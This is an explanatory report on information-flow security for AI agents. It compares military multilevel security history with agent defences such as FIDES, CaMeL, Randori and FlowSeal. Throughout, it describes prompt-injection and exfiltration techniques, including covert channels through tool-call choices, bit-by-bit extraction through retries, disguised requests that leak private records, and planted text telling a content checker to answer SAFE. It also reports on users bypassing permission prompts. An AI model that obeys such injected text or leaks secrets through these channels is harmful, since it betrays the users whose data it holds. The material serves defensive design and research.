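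Unix refuses to delete a directory that contains files, so an unclassified user could find out whether a directory holds any Secret files by trying to delete it. A Trojan horse could send a message this way by adding and removing files, at about half a bit per second on the machine Gligor used. Multics did not have this channel because it allowed users to delete non-empty directories. Changing Unix to do the same could have broken programs that relied on the refusal.

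The office assistant can leak in the same way. Once it has read the merger email, the label check stops it from telling the manager about Thursday's meeting. A manager who usually gets such messages could guess from the silence that something confidential has arrived. If an outsider asks about the merger and the assistant replies that it can't share that email, the reply confirms that the email exists.

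The assistant could use a version of the British answer and give the same reply whether or not such an email exists. That works only if it also gives that reply to people who ask about mergers that aren't happening. A cover story would require the assistant to lie, and people might make decisions based on the lie.

### How much an agent's calls can reveal

An outsider may learn something from which tools an agent calls, how many calls it makes or whether it finishes the task. There is a simple limit on how much. Suppose the outsider can see k calls and can distinguish m options for each. There are then mᵏ possible sequences, which can reveal at most

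log₂(mᵏ) = k log₂ m bits.

For example, five calls with eight options each reveal at most 15 bits. If the agent might also make no call, that counts as another option. Repeating the task raises the limit in proportion to the number of runs.

The options include everything the outsider can distinguish, such as the arguments and the timing. If one argument is a 100-character search query of letters and spaces, a single call could carry up to 475 bits, enough for a short confidential message. The limit is therefore useful only if the program also checks the arguments' labels or restricts the arguments to a short list.

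The Orange Book's thresholds fit agents poorly because agents work slowly. Suppose an agent makes 22 visible calls in three minutes, each with eight options. Those calls could reveal up to 66 bits, enough for one of Gligor's 64-bit keys, at less than 0.4 bits per second. That rate is acceptable in most settings under the Orange Book. For an agent, it makes more sense to limit the total number of bits leaked about each secret than the number leaked per second.

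Even a limit on the total information leaked does not answer Proctor and Neumann's objection, because a secret can be a single bit, such as whether a merger is going ahead, and one visible tool call can reveal it.

### What FIDES and CaMeL leave open

FIDES controls what each call sends but lets confidential data influence which calls the agent makes. In its formal definition of explicit secrecy, the agent's tools read and change a store of data. Write d₁ ≈ d₂ if two stores contain the same public data. Suppose the agent starts with d₁ and makes a sequence of calls whose combined effect on the store is the function g. Explicit secrecy requires

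g(d₁) ≈ g(d₂) whenever d₁ ≈ d₂.

The same g appears on both sides, so the definition compares what one sequence of calls would do to two stores. But an agent that started with d₂ might choose different calls, with a different effect h. Noninterference requires g(d₁) ≈ h(d₂). Suppose an agent marks a public calendar "busy" if the worker has an email about a merger and "free" otherwise. Writing "busy" has the same effect on any calendar, so the agent satisfies explicit secrecy, but anyone who sees the calendar still learns whether the email exists.

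Costa and colleagues accepted this weakness because noninterference would block too many useful calls. They note the same choice in web browsers and TaintDroid, which tracks private data on Android phones. Their model also leaves out timing and network packet sizes.

CaMeL has a model write a program and then tracks labels as the program runs. Because a program's choices can leak data, CaMeL has a stricter mode in which anything the program does after testing a confidential value takes on that value's label. If the program is written to send an email only when an account balance is high, CaMeL can block the email even though its text is harmless.

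Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, identify two remaining leaks. One is a form of Denning's implicit flow. CaMeL changes a variable's label only when the program assigns it a value. If a test on confidential data makes the program skip the assignment, the variable keeps its public label, even though its unchanged value reveals the result of the test.

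The other leak comes from retrying. When a policy blocks the program, ordinary code outside the label tracking asks the model for another attempt. Whether the policy blocked the first attempt may depend on a secret, so the retry can reveal one bit of it. Most systems tolerate a one-bit leak, but here an attacker could extract the whole secret one bit at a time through repeated attempts. CaMeL censors the error messages it passes to the next attempt, which helps but doesn't guarantee that the secret stays protected.

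### A proof for unpredictable models

Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language for agents, the LLMbda calculus, in which every value and conversation has a label. They proved a form of noninterference for every program in the language, including programs that run code written by the model, and verified the proof with Lean, a proof-checking program.

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so two runs may differ even when no secret has changed. The theorem therefore compares probabilities. Take two starting points that differ only in their confidential data, and let μ(q) and ν(q) be the probabilities that each produces the visible result q. Some runs never finish, so each set of probabilities may add up to less than 1. The theorem guarantees that there is a third set of probabilities ω, adding up to at most 1, with

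μ(q) ≤ ω(q) and ν(q) ≤ ω(q) for every q.

If every run finishes, μ and ν each add up to 1. They must then both equal ω, so the visible results have the same probabilities whatever the secret is. If some runs fail, let f and f′ be the probabilities of failure from the two starting points. Then

½ Σ |μ(q) − ν(q)| ≤ (f + f′)/2.

For example, with failure rates of 4% and 6%, the left side is at most 0.05. The theorem also allows the outsider to learn something from the failure itself. A call that a policy blocks counts as a failure, so repeated attempts would be as dangerous here as in CaMeL if ordinary code outside the language controlled them.

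The agent Randori first tests its program in an artificial environment with no real data, corrects mistakes there, and then runs the finished program on the real data. The retry loop is written in the same language as the program, so the theorem covers it too. The theorem does not cover response times, because the model of the language has no clock.

Even with this guarantee, Randori completed 75% of AgentDojo's banking tasks with GPT-5.2 when there were no attacks. CaMeL completed 67% with its policy checks off, which is within the margin of error of Randori's result, and 38% with them on. With three different models, Randori resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.

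Part of that usefulness comes from letting the agent treat some untrusted data as trusted. When the researchers removed this option, the share of tasks completed fell from 75% to 63% with one model and from 65% to 54% with another. They proved that the option cannot weaken the protection of secrets, though it can give an attacker more influence over what the agent does.

### Which channels an outsider can use

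The military worried about a spy with an account on the same computer. Someone attacking an agent is usually elsewhere and sees only what reaches the outside world, such as visits to a website they run, messages they receive and changes to public pages. They cannot see the agent read an email, and can measure the load on its processor only if they share the machine. Channels like the one Hu found are therefore mainly a problem for companies that run many customers' agents on the same hardware.

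Random delays, which both fuzzy time and the Pump relied on, are also less useful here. They obscure when something happened, but an agent can reveal a secret through its choice of which page to visit, and a delay doesn't hide that choice.

A covert channel also needs a sender, such as a Trojan horse, and Proctor and Neumann thought most channels were tolerable on a system known to have none. An agent's planner becomes a sender if it has read both an attacker's instructions and a secret, so designs that hide untrusted text from the planner also make covert channels harder to exploit. But if a quarantined model reads a hostile email together with a confidential one, and the planner acts on the model's yes-or-no answer, the attacker can extract one bit per answer.

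An agent can leak information without receiving hostile instructions. A user might ask the agent to book a flight if the merger goes ahead, and anyone who can see the booking learns that it is going ahead. Proctor and Neumann described a similar leak on military computers, where users could sometimes learn secrets from how busy the system was at other security levels.

The most reliable protection is to prevent outsiders from seeing what the agent does after it reads a secret. The program could limit the agent to internal tools and a few approved websites, but it then couldn't research the merger on the open web. The agent could also finish its public calls before it opens anything confidential. This has little downside when the calls don't depend on the secret, but it is impossible when they do, as with the flight.

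Limiting the number of visible calls is easier but still leaks a few bits. That may be acceptable when the secret is a long report. Passwords and keys are better kept away from the model altogether, much as banks and armed forces do their cryptography in separate hardware. The agent's program can store a password and insert it into a call without showing it to the model. This does not work for the merger email, because the model has to read the email to summarise it for the worker.

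## Declassification and endorsement

An intelligence analyst sometimes has to turn a Top Secret report into a Secret one for commanders in the field. The analyst removes the sensitive paragraphs, but the ban on writing down prevents saving the rest as a Secret file because the word processor has read Top Secret data. The office assistant has the integrity version of the same problem. Its user wants it to act on a colleague's request for a meeting, but the integrity check prevents that once the newsletter is in the context.

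Some jobs need an exception to the flow rules. Declassification means deliberately releasing confidential data to people its label excludes, as when an analyst releases an edited report. Endorsement means deliberately treating untrusted data as trusted for some purpose, as when a program lets an outsider's email determine whether to create a calendar entry. Askarov and Myers (2011) note that many programs that people consider secure have to violate noninterference in limited ways. These exceptions are dangerous because an attacker who can trigger one no longer needs to break the rules.

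### System Z and the right to change a label

John McLean's System Z, described in *Reasoning About Security Models* (1987), showed that the Bell-LaPadula rules do not specify who may change a label. The system has a single operation. When anyone requests access to a file, the system lowers every user and file to the lowest level and grants the request. Everyone can then read everything without reading up or writing down, because only one level is left.

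System Z therefore satisfies the Basic Security Theorem, which some people cited as a reason to trust systems built on the model. Under this theorem, a system is secure if it starts in a secure state and every operation leads to another secure state. McLean objected that such a theorem holds for any definition of a secure state, even one that lets people read data above their clearance, so it cannot show that the definition is right. He concluded that a definition of security must also restrict the steps from one state to the next.

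Defenders of the model replied that it implicitly included strong tranquility, under which labels never change. McLean answered that the 1976 edition did not mention tranquility and that one of its rules for Multics violated it. He found this understandable, because a model that banned all label changes would be too restrictive to use.

Bell (1988), in *Concerning "Modeling" of Computer Security*, noted that the original 1973 report had included tranquility, so designers who wanted it could add it. He also described a case in which lowering every label is right. Forward observers, who work close to the enemy, might carry a computer that overwrites every file when they are about to be captured and then marks the empty files Unclassified. The model represents the change of labels but not the overwriting, so in the model this computer looks just like System Z. According to Bell, many approved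 systems had such a function.

Bell and McLean disagreed about whether the Bell-LaPadula model was at fault, but they wanted similar additions to it. Bell's version of weak tranquility allows a label to change only at the request of someone authorized to change it. McLean suggested adding a security officer and roles such as downgrader. He admitted that, without them, even his own stricter rules would let someone lower a file's label whenever nobody had the file open.

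An agent would have the same flaw if the model could call a tool that relabels an email as trusted and the program didn't count this as a consequential call. A planted instruction to use that tool would then let every later call pass the integrity check. The power to change labels has to stay with the user, an administrator or code that the model cannot control.

### Guards and their screeners

Bell and LaPadula exempted some programs, called trusted subjects, from the ban on writing down. Bell traces the idea to an early secure version of Unix at MITRE, where the original ban had proved too simple. The analyst's word processor could be a trusted subject. However, the model does not limit what a trusted subject writes, so a word processor that copied the whole Top Secret report into a Secret file would comply with the model. Somebody has to verify by other means that the program releases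 only what the analyst chose.

Another approach is to handle exceptions with a guard, which sits between two computers at different security levels, inspects the data sent between them, and blocks or releases it. Logicon's *FORSCOM Security Monitor (FSM) Computer Program Development Specification* (1981) describes two guards. One, the ACCAT Guard, connected computers at different levels over the ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet. Users on either side could send mail to the other side or query its databases. If they wrote a query in ordinary English, the guard's staff translated it into the form the database required.

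A person called the Security Watch Officer had to approve everything going down to the lower level, and a queue formed at this step. After a round of tests, the project asked for a way to release some data automatically, to reduce the officer's workload and make the system respond faster.

The FORSCOM Guard was meant to provide this. The US Army's Forces Command had a Top Secret computer in the Pentagon's worldwide command system and wanted people at sites with lower clearances to use it. Without a guard, the command would have had to pay to upgrade those sites to Top Secret.

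1. A user at one of the sites logs on to the guard, which logs the user on to the Top Secret computer.
2. The guard checks each command the user types and refuses those that are malformed or that such users may not give.
3. When the computer replies, the guard compares the reply with a fixed list of system prompts. If the reply exactly matches a prompt expected at that point in the session, the guard passes it on.
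4. Any other reply goes to a human screener, who reads it one screen at a time, accepts or rejects it, and then confirms the decision.

Step 3 saves the screener from reading routine prompts, which look the same whatever secrets the computer holds. But anything that varies, such as a message from another user, still has to wait for a person to review it. The wait matters more than with mail, because the user is in the middle of a terminal session.

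An exact comparison can show only whether someone approved the same text in advance, so it can't be used to assess a new sentence. A filter that searched for forbidden words would catch a codeword left in by accident, but it would miss a paraphrase and block harmless messages that contained the word. Some secrets involve no suspicious words. Just before a military operation, for example, the destination of a food delivery could reveal where troops are going.

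Logicon wanted the release software to be simple enough to verify formally. A proof could show that no variable text was released to a lower security level until a screener had viewed all of it and approved it, but not that the screener was right to approve it.

### Hidden data and the print-and-fax remedy

A screener also sees only what appears on the screen. Suppose an authorized person approves a Top Secret satellite photograph, and the analyst then pastes it into a Secret report. A virus on the analyst's computer could have hidden other secrets in the image file.

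A small image of 512 by 512 pixels, with each pixel's brightness stored as an 8-bit number, can hide about 5,000 words of text. Changing the last bit of a number alters that pixel's brightness by one step out of 256, which nobody would notice. With one such bit per pixel, the image can carry 262,144 hidden bits.

One remedy is lossy compression, which discards fine detail and is likely to destroy data hidden in it. Another, called print-and-fax, turns the document into a plain image and keeps a log of it. This removes deleted paragraphs and hidden fields that are still in the file, and the log lets investigators trace a leak. Neither method removes a secret that is visible on the page, or one that a virus has encoded in the choice of words.

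The same idea can help with text coming into an agent. A program that passed the agent only what a person would see on the screen would remove the hidden instructions that Zscaler found on web pages. It would not remove a visible instruction, such as the one in the newsletter.

### Releases that are harmless only one at a time

A government may be willing to release any one of its satellite photographs but not the whole collection, which is known as the problem of aggregation. The collection would reveal what the satellites can do and what the government's intelligence agencies have been interested in over the years.

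Labels handle aggregation badly. Under Denning's rules, the join of two unclassified labels is unclassified, so a collection of a thousand unclassified photographs is also unclassified, even if together they reveal something sensitive. A guard that judges each photograph separately will eventually release the whole collection.

Sabelfeld and Sands give the example of a shop whose policy lets its software reveal at most four digits of a customer's card number per purchase. An attacker who can choose which digits are revealed can get all 16 in four purchases by choosing different ones each time.

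An agent that answers questions from outsiders has the same weakness. The office assistant might reasonably tell a customer whether the worker is free at two o'clock on Tuesday. But a customer who asked the same question about each of the forty working hours would learn the worker's calendar for the week.

To prevent this, the program has to record earlier releases and limit the total for each secret. It also has to identify which releases concern the same secret and which recipients might share what they learn. Both are much harder to establish than the label on a single file.

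### Releases that an attacker cannot influence

The attacker in the card example succeeds by choosing which digits the shop reveals. Robust declassification is a requirement that rules this out: an attacker must not be able to affect whether a system releases information or what it releases. Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic, in *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*, illustrate it with a program of one line:

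if x then y := declassify(z)

Here z is secret, anyone can read y, and the program copies z into y only if x is true. An attacker who can change x controls whether the release happens, and one who can copy another secret into z controls what the program releases. The release is robust only if an attacker can do neither.

The requirement can be written as a formula. Let out(s, a) be what the attacker observes when the secrets are s and the attacker's input is a. For programs that always finish, a release is robust if, for all secrets s and s′ and all inputs a and a′,

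out(s, a) = out(s′, a) implies out(s, a′) = out(s′, a′).

In other words, if the attacker can't distinguish two secrets with one input, they can't with any other. The one-line program fails this test when the attacker controls x, because they can distinguish values of z only by setting x to true.

Robustness lets designers study what the system releases when nobody attacks it, without having to imagine every possible attack. They still have to decide whether those releases are sensible, because a program that always publishes all its secrets, whatever anyone does, is also robust.

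For an agent, the integrity check provides much of this protection. Costa and colleagues point out that requiring consequential calls to be trusted is a form of robust declassification, because any release of information then follows from trusted text.

The arguments of the call need the same protection. Suppose the lawyers' email gives the date of a meeting about the merger, and the worker asks the agent to send that date to a caterer. The planner chooses the call and the recipient from the worker's request alone. To find the date, it has a quarantined model read all three emails, including the newsletter, which contains an instruction to answer with the purchase price. The newsletter's author did not cause the agent to message the caterer but has changed what the message reveals. Here the planner can easily prevent the leak by giving the quarantined model only the lawyers' email.

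Often a program cannot be made robust. A login screen, for example, lets a stranger choose the password to try, and each guess reveals something different. Myers and colleagues therefore add an endorsement operation that marks a particular piece of untrusted data as trusted. This gives a weaker guarantee, called qualified robustness, under which untrusted data can have only a limited effect on what the program releases.

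### Answers of a fixed type

Restricting the form in which untrusted text reaches the planner can limit its influence. In FIDES, the planner can ask the quarantined model a question and specify the type of answer, such as yes or no, or one item from a list. The program enforces this by constrained decoding, which allows the model to produce only tokens that fit the type at each step. An attacker who controls the quarantined model can make it give a wrong answer but cannot make it pass an instruction to the planner.

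Costa and colleagues add a value's type to its label. An answer taken from a stranger's email is still untrusted, but its label also records that it is only a yes or no. As a form of endorsement, a policy can then allow the planner to act on untrusted yes-or-no answers but not on untrusted text.

In one example, the user asks the agent to read three emails and create a calendar event if one contains a meeting request.

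1. The email tool returns the messages, and the program hides their text in variables.
2. The planner asks the quarantined model whether there is a meeting request, and specifies a yes-or-no answer.
3. The planner reads the answer, which is yes.
4. The planner has the quarantined model extract the details of the event into another variable, which the planner does not read.
5. The planner calls the calendar tool with that variable.

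An answer with m possible values can carry at most log₂ m bits from an attacker to the planner. The number of options also limits how much information an agent's visible calls can carry.

| What the planner learns | Possible values | Maximum influence |
|---|---|---|
| Whether an email requests a meeting | 2 | 1 bit |
| Which of three tasks an email calls for | 3 | 1.58 bits |
| Which of fifty emails request a meeting | 2⁵⁰ | 50 bits |
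| A ten-digit account number | 10¹⁰ | 33.2 bits |

The figure of fifty bits in the third row applies if the attacker controls every answer. A hostile email can change only its own answer if the quarantined model reads one email at a time, but it could change all fifty if the model reads the emails together. The planner may need only one bit, indicating whether there is any meeting request, however many emails there are.

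These figures are a poor guide to how much harm an attacker could do. Fifty yes-or-no answers carry more information than an account number, but if each answer only determines whether the program highlights an email, the worst result is that it highlights the wrong emails. A false account number could send the worker's money to a thief. A single bit can do as much harm. If an agent has instructions to pay a supplier $150,000 when an email confirms delivery, an attacker can trigger the payment with a forged email that changes one answer from no to yes.

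The risk depends on which actions the answer can trigger. Types help because they let a designer list the possible outcomes. If the planner chooses among scheduling a meeting, sending an out-of-office reply and forwarding the email, the designer can consider the worst result of each. Forwarding the email is fairly safe if the recipient is a fixed colleague, but not if the address comes from the email itself.

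The one-bit limit applies only to the planner's decision, so the designer also has to consider the tool call's arguments. In the calendar example, the details of the event come from the email as ordinary text. The newsletter could therefore cause a yes answer and also supply the time, place and guests of a false meeting. If the calendar sends invitations, the attacker could get one.

There is little experimental evidence on whether typed answers work well in FIDES. Costa and colleagues left them out of the version they tested because most AgentDojo tasks did not need them.

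### Language models as screeners

A fixed type does not work when the agent has to send ordinary prose. Similarly, the FORSCOM Guard could not automatically release messages that were new to it, so it passed them to a person. An agent's program can pass its prose to another language model, which is faster than a person and can recognise a paraphrase.

Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, built such a system, called FlowSeal. It protects private records held by a personal assistant from outsiders who try to talk the assistant into revealing them. In one scenario, Jane's agent knows Mark's mental health diagnosis, and his ex-wife Emily wants to find out what it is. FlowSeal works in four steps:

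1. Each private record has a label naming its owner and the people who may receive it.
2. Ordinary code intercepts every tool call and keeps track of which records the agent has read.
3. When the agent tries to write or send something, the code checks the destination. It allows approved recipients and blocks those on a blacklist.
4. For anyone else, it sends the protected records and the proposed message to a separate model, the content checker, which answers SAFE or BLOCKED.

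The checker does not see the agent's conversation with the outsider, so Emily's excuses cannot influence it directly. The check also happens even if the agent fails to recognise that a privacy decision is involved.

That failure is common when privacy depends on the agent's own judgement. Shim and colleagues tested an earlier defence that instructs the agent to verify who is asking and get the owner's consent before sharing anything. The attacks its designers had considered exposed at most 3% of the sensitive items. Three new attacks that disguised the request exposed far more. The table shows the percentage of sensitive items leaked across three runs of each of 105 scenarios.

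| What the attacker asks the agent to do | Earlier defence | FlowSeal |
|---|---|---|
| Fill in a blank section of a shared document | 52.2 | 0.5 |
| Delete the false entries from a list of true and false ones | 75.6 | 2.3 |
| Put the details in a shared document and reply by email only that the job is complete | 43.8 | 2.2 |

In the second attack, the agent writes nothing sensitive, so a word filter would find nothing to block. But a reader can infer that the entries the agent leaves in place are true. FlowSeal's checker is instructed to block anything that states, summarises, confirms or denies a protected record.

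With FlowSeal, the agent also completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 44.7% for the earlier defence and 75.9% for the best of the others tested. It was 37% slower than an agent with no defence and cost about two cents more per run, which is less than any human screener would cost.

These results depended on the checker's judgement. When the researchers replaced it with a rule that blocked every message to an unknown recipient, the agent completed no harmless tasks. With a rule that allowed every message, 24.9% of the sensitive items leaked in the shared-document attack.

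FlowSeal did less well when sharing was the right thing to do. In a test where the records' owner was willing to consent, the agent using FlowSeal shared the requested items 32.7% of the time, compared with 61% to 85.6% for the other defences tested. This was mainly because the agent asked for consent less often with FlowSeal.

A correct SAFE verdict means that the message contains nothing from the protected records, so the restrictive label it inherited from the agent's context was unnecessary. Strictly speaking, only the owner's consent declassifies anything. If the checker wrongly answers SAFE, the secret gets out without anyone's consent. Shim and colleagues prove that protected information can reach an unapproved recipient only if the checker makes this mistake.

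Some paraphrases got past the checker. An attacker could also split a secret across several messages that each look harmless. This is another case of aggregation, and a checker that judges one message at a time is poorly suited to detecting it.

A more serious objection is that the checker may itself read hostile text. The protected records could include an email from a stranger, and an outsider can persuade an agent to copy particular wording into its outgoing message. The email or the copied wording could contain an instruction to answer SAFE, and that one-bit answer can release a message of any length.

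Shim and colleagues excluded prompt injection from their tests, arguing that recent models resist it better and that other tools deal with it. Their results therefore show that an isolated checker can resist ordinary deception, but leave open whether it can resist text written to subvert it. Adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues beat most of the filters they were tried on, so there is reason to expect that some such text would work.

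A program could help by removing untrusted records before the check, or by showing the checker only the most influential passages, as GIF does for its judge. But the checker still has to read the proposed message, and it cannot compare that message with a record it has not seen. A model judge is therefore better suited to reducing the number of harmless messages a person must review than to deciding alone whether the merger email may leave the company.

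### When the untrusted text is the instruction

Some tasks require an agent to obey untrusted text, as in the AgentDojo banking tasks that tell it to follow the instructions in a file. When FIDES blocks a payment because it depends on such text, Costa and colleagues count this as the intended result, but to the user, the agent has failed to pay a bill.

A typed answer doesn't solve this. The program can require the quarantined model to return an amount and a ten-digit account number, which keeps any other text in the file away from the planner. But a thief's account number also has ten digits, so checking the type can't confirm that the account belongs to the company the user owes.

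The user could endorse the whole file by telling the agent to trust it, which is reasonable if the user wrote the file. If the file is a bill that arrived by email, the endorsement also covers anything an attacker has added, including a request for a second payment. A narrower endorsement would let the file determine one payment up to a stated amount and nothing else. The user could also approve each payment, but would have to know whether the account number is correct.

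A better solution is to check the bill against data the attacker could not have written. If the user has paid the same electricity company before, the program can take the account number from its own records and use the bill only for the amount. With eight approved payees, the bill can select one of eight accounts, none of which belongs to the attacker. This gives it three bits of influence over where the money goes. An attacker could still inflate the amount, so the program also needs to limit it.

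Designers can also endorse untrusted data without noticing. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to change a password if there has been a suspicious transaction. The amounts and dates of transactions were labeled trusted, and their descriptions untrusted. The agent saw a large amount, judged it suspicious, and changed the password without reading the description. Costa and colleagues note that this broke no policy. But although a bank records the amount of a transfer accurately, the sender chooses it. An outsider whose transfer appeared in the list could therefore trigger the password change by sending enough money.

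The hardest case is a first bill from a new supplier, because the program has no earlier payment to compare it with and every detail it could check comes from the bill itself. Somebody has to confirm the account number another way, such as by phoning the supplier on a number obtained elsewhere.

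## Confirmation prompts, workarounds and cost

When a security rule blocks something useful, the easiest remedy is to ask the user whether to go ahead. A military message system in Hawaii did this in the late 1970s, and coding agents do it today. Asking works only if people read each question before answering. If the questions come too often, people look for ways to switch them off.

### The Military Message Experiment

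In the late 1960s, delays in delivering military messages worsened two crises involving the American ships Liberty and Pueblo. Congress investigated, and the Pentagon later tested whether headquarters staff could handle their messages on a computer. The trial ran from May 1977 to September 1979 at the headquarters of the US Pacific command in Hawaii. As Wilson, Goodwin and Bersoff report in *Military Message Experiment* (1982), the operations staff had 25 terminals connected to one computer. They used a program called SIGMA to read, file, draft and send messages at four security levels, from Unclassified to Top Secret.

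The computer's operating system was not secure, so SIGMA only simulated multilevel security. To users, it behaved as if it ran on a security kernel, which was enough to show how people would react to the rules. SIGMA divided the screen into windows, each with its own security level. Lights on the keyboard showed the level of the window the user was typing in, and lights beside the screen showed the highest level on display.

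An early design of SIGMA strictly enforced the ban on writing information to a lower classification level. Officers could not have used its reply feature, which filled in the addresses, subject and references, to send an Unclassified answer to a Secret message. The users said this was unacceptable, so the designers added a trusted process, a program exempt from the ban, and made the user press a special key whenever it passed information down a level.

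Ames and Oestreicher (1978), in *Design of a Message Processing System for a Multilevel Secure Environment*, explain why even routine work needed the exemption:

1. A user searches a Secret file for messages with a certain word in the subject line. The search runs at Secret, so its results are Secret too.
2. One of the messages it finds is Unclassified, and the user wants to change it.
3. Under the strict rule, the Secret program can't tell the Unclassified program which message to open. The user has to read the message's identifier on the screen and type it in again.
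4. With the exemption, SIGMA passes the identifier down after the user presses the key.

Ames and Oestreicher reasoned that a user who retyped the identifier would move the same information to a lower classification anyway. They let the program pass only a small amount of information in a fixed format, so the shortcut could leak no more than the user's own typing. Lowering the classification of a whole text took longer because SIGMA cleared the screen, showed the text 19 lines at a time, and required the user to confirm all of it.

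### Keys that few users understood

Interviews at the end of the experiment showed that few users understood the security rules or the purpose of the lights and confirmation keys. Most users found the confirmations annoying. Only a few objected to reviewing a text before lowering its classification, and nobody minded choosing a classification when they started a message. Users may have objected less to reviewing texts because they could judge what a text said, but had nothing to judge when asked to pass on an identifier.

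Wilson and colleagues offer three explanations for the lack of understanding. The first group of trained users had moved to other posts, and later training emphasized security less. The staff worked in a Top Secret area, so they rarely had to think about who was cleared for what. They also trusted computers completely to protect classified data, although security tests of other systems had nearly always shown that such trust was unjustified.

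Wilson and colleagues point out that a confirmation key limits how much a malicious program can pass down, even if the user presses it without thinking, because each release needs another key press. This slows a leak, as limits on covert channels do, but it offers little protection when a single action does all the harm, such as a payment to a thief.

Wilson and colleagues concluded that the restrictions were tolerable and that designers could build an acceptable interface on a security kernel. They relied on interviews and observations of people at work. From these they could tell whether users put up with a prompt, but they couldn't tell whether users would notice a bad one.

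Lipner (2015) drew the opposite conclusion in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*, writing that the experiment showed a system based on the Bell-LaPadula model to be "almost unusable". The two accounts are compatible if they refer to different versions of the rules. Users rejected the strict rules before the system was finished and later tolerated the version with exceptions.

According to Lipner, systems that followed the model without the exceptions were unusable, but adding them undermined the model's soundness. In *A Security Model for Military Message Systems* (1984), Carl Landwehr, Constance Heitmeyer and John McLean argued that designers should derive the rules from the application. For a message system, that meant rules about messages, files and releases instead of a general model with exemptions.

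### Products that few people bought

The Orange Book expected manufacturers to earn one of its lower grades first and then work their way up. But by 1990, only Multics and SCOMP had completed evaluation as general-purpose operating systems at class B2 or above.

Evaluation was slow and contentious. The Orange Book's drafters had named RACF, IBM's security add-on for mainframes, as an example of class C2, but it earned only C1 in 1984. According to Lipner, people at the time thought this was because RACF did not ensure that new files were free of data from deleted ones. IBM's engineers believed that ensuring this would slow the machine too much. Evaluators also demanded design documents that the Orange Book hardly mentioned for the lower classes. Manufacturers hired people to write them, and the documents satisfied the evaluators but did not guide the programmers. An online forum about what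 the Orange Book meant collected more than 2,500 entries.

Digital Equipment Corporation cancelled its VAX security kernel in 1990 because too few customers wanted it. The kernel was the last system that a major manufacturer submitted for high-security evaluation. IBM had built a B2 version of Xenix, a kind of Unix for personal computers, but gave it to a security consultancy instead of continuing to sell it.

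Lipner, who worked on the VAX kernel, looks back on it in a statement included in Neumann's *Exploratory Investigation of Hardware-Software for Highly Assured Multilevel Security (MLS)* (2024). He thinks usability and complexity were probably a major reason customers stayed away. Computers had also become cheap enough to give people a separate one for each security level. Private companies had little use for the products because they do not handle information the way the government handles classified files. He believes most of the kernel's code and detailed design documents have been lost.

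After the purchase, buyers also had to pay to modify many of their applications and train their staff, since even an experienced Unix administrator needed considerable extra instruction to run a multilevel system. Many sites installed one without ever using its multilevel features. Cryptosmith's *LOCK* describes a relatively successful system, designed to exceed the Orange Book's highest grade, but its makers installed only about two dozen of them in military command centers.

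The labels did not cause all of this, since manufacturers also fought with evaluators over C2 products, which had no labels. C2 products succeeded commercially because the government required its agencies to use them for national security information and because most manufacturers had their standard systems evaluated at that class.

### The RAF's stores system

From 1989 to 1999, Britain's Royal Air Force spent £500 million on the Logistics Information Technology System (LITS), which was meant to manage stores at its 80 bases. Jet fuel and boot polish were classified Restricted, while special stores such as nuclear bombs were classified Secret. The developers built two databases and connected them with a one-way pump.

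The requirements kept changing, and costs rose. When the government relaxed its classification rules after the Cold War, almost all the remaining Secret information turned out to be static, such as operating manuals for bombs that were no longer kept at the bases. To save money, the RAF put this information on a CD and locked it in a safe.

Multilevel security was only one reason for the expense, since large government computer projects often go over budget. But the designers had built a permanent connection between two security levels for data that hardly ever changed. An agent's designer could make the same mistake by tracking labels through every step of a task when only one file is confidential and a person could handle it separately.

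### Officials who went around the rules

People who find a secure system too awkward may use one with no protection. Kurt Volker, an American diplomat, said he texted from his personal phone because he couldn't get into his government one. During the coronavirus pandemic, British ministers held cabinet meetings over Zoom because the government's encrypted videoconferencing terminals were classified and ministers could not take them home. American forces in Afghanistan communicated with drones without encryption because they feared that involving the National Security Agency would make the drones unusable.

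None of these cases involved a multilevel computer, but the NSA had similar trouble with one. Tom Van Vleck, who worked on Multics, recalls in Neumann's report that the agency tried to use multilevel security on a Multics machine called Dockmaster. The staff ended up changing the rules locally in ways he thinks were probably against regulations.

These workarounds can make a strict rule less safe than a looser one. If half the users switch off a rule that blocks 99% of leaks, it stops only about half of all leaks, assuming those users handle the same kind of data as everyone else. A rule that blocks 80% of leaks stops more if everyone leaves it on.

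### What survived in Windows and Linux

The military rules have lasted longest where ordinary users rarely notice them. Windows, for example, stops less trusted programs from changing more trusted files. A program downloaded with Internet Explorer had a low integrity level, so it could not alter the user's existing files unless the user raised that level.

Microsoft dropped Biba's ban on reading less trusted data and did not use the levels to protect the base system from the user. Enforcing these stricter rules would have meant even more confirmation prompts. According to Lipner, who later worked at Microsoft, the company adjusted the balance between strictness and convenience over several releases, starting with Vista. Under this compromise, the default rules let malware read and steal files that it cannot change.

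SELinux, which the NSA developed, adds compulsory rules to Linux and is also part of Android. It uses type enforcement, which was also central to LOCK. A table specifies which kinds of program may use which kinds of file, so an attacker who takes over a web server does not automatically gain control of other services on the same machine. The people who configure the system write the table in advance, so a phone's owner never has to answer questions about it.

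This works well for a web server because the server does much the same thing every day. An administrator can record what it does for a while, then block everything else. The method is harder to apply to an assistant whose user may ask for something new every hour.

### How often people approve an agent's requests

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked users for approval by default before running a command or changing a file. Users approved 93% of these requests according to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026).

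These figures don't prove that people were careless. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of all commands. An experiment that Anthropic commissioned provides better evidence. A research company paid 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The company recorded each tester's answer, but approving the request did not run the command.

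Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. About 17% of those who saw the command early in a session refused, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered at least 50 requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users, but they knew that someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful. Anthropic published the results to support replacing the prompts, but the gap is too large to dismiss for that reason.

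Many users had already found ways to avoid the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that let the agent run some commands without asking. Most of these rules were very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which can do almost as much. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission checks.

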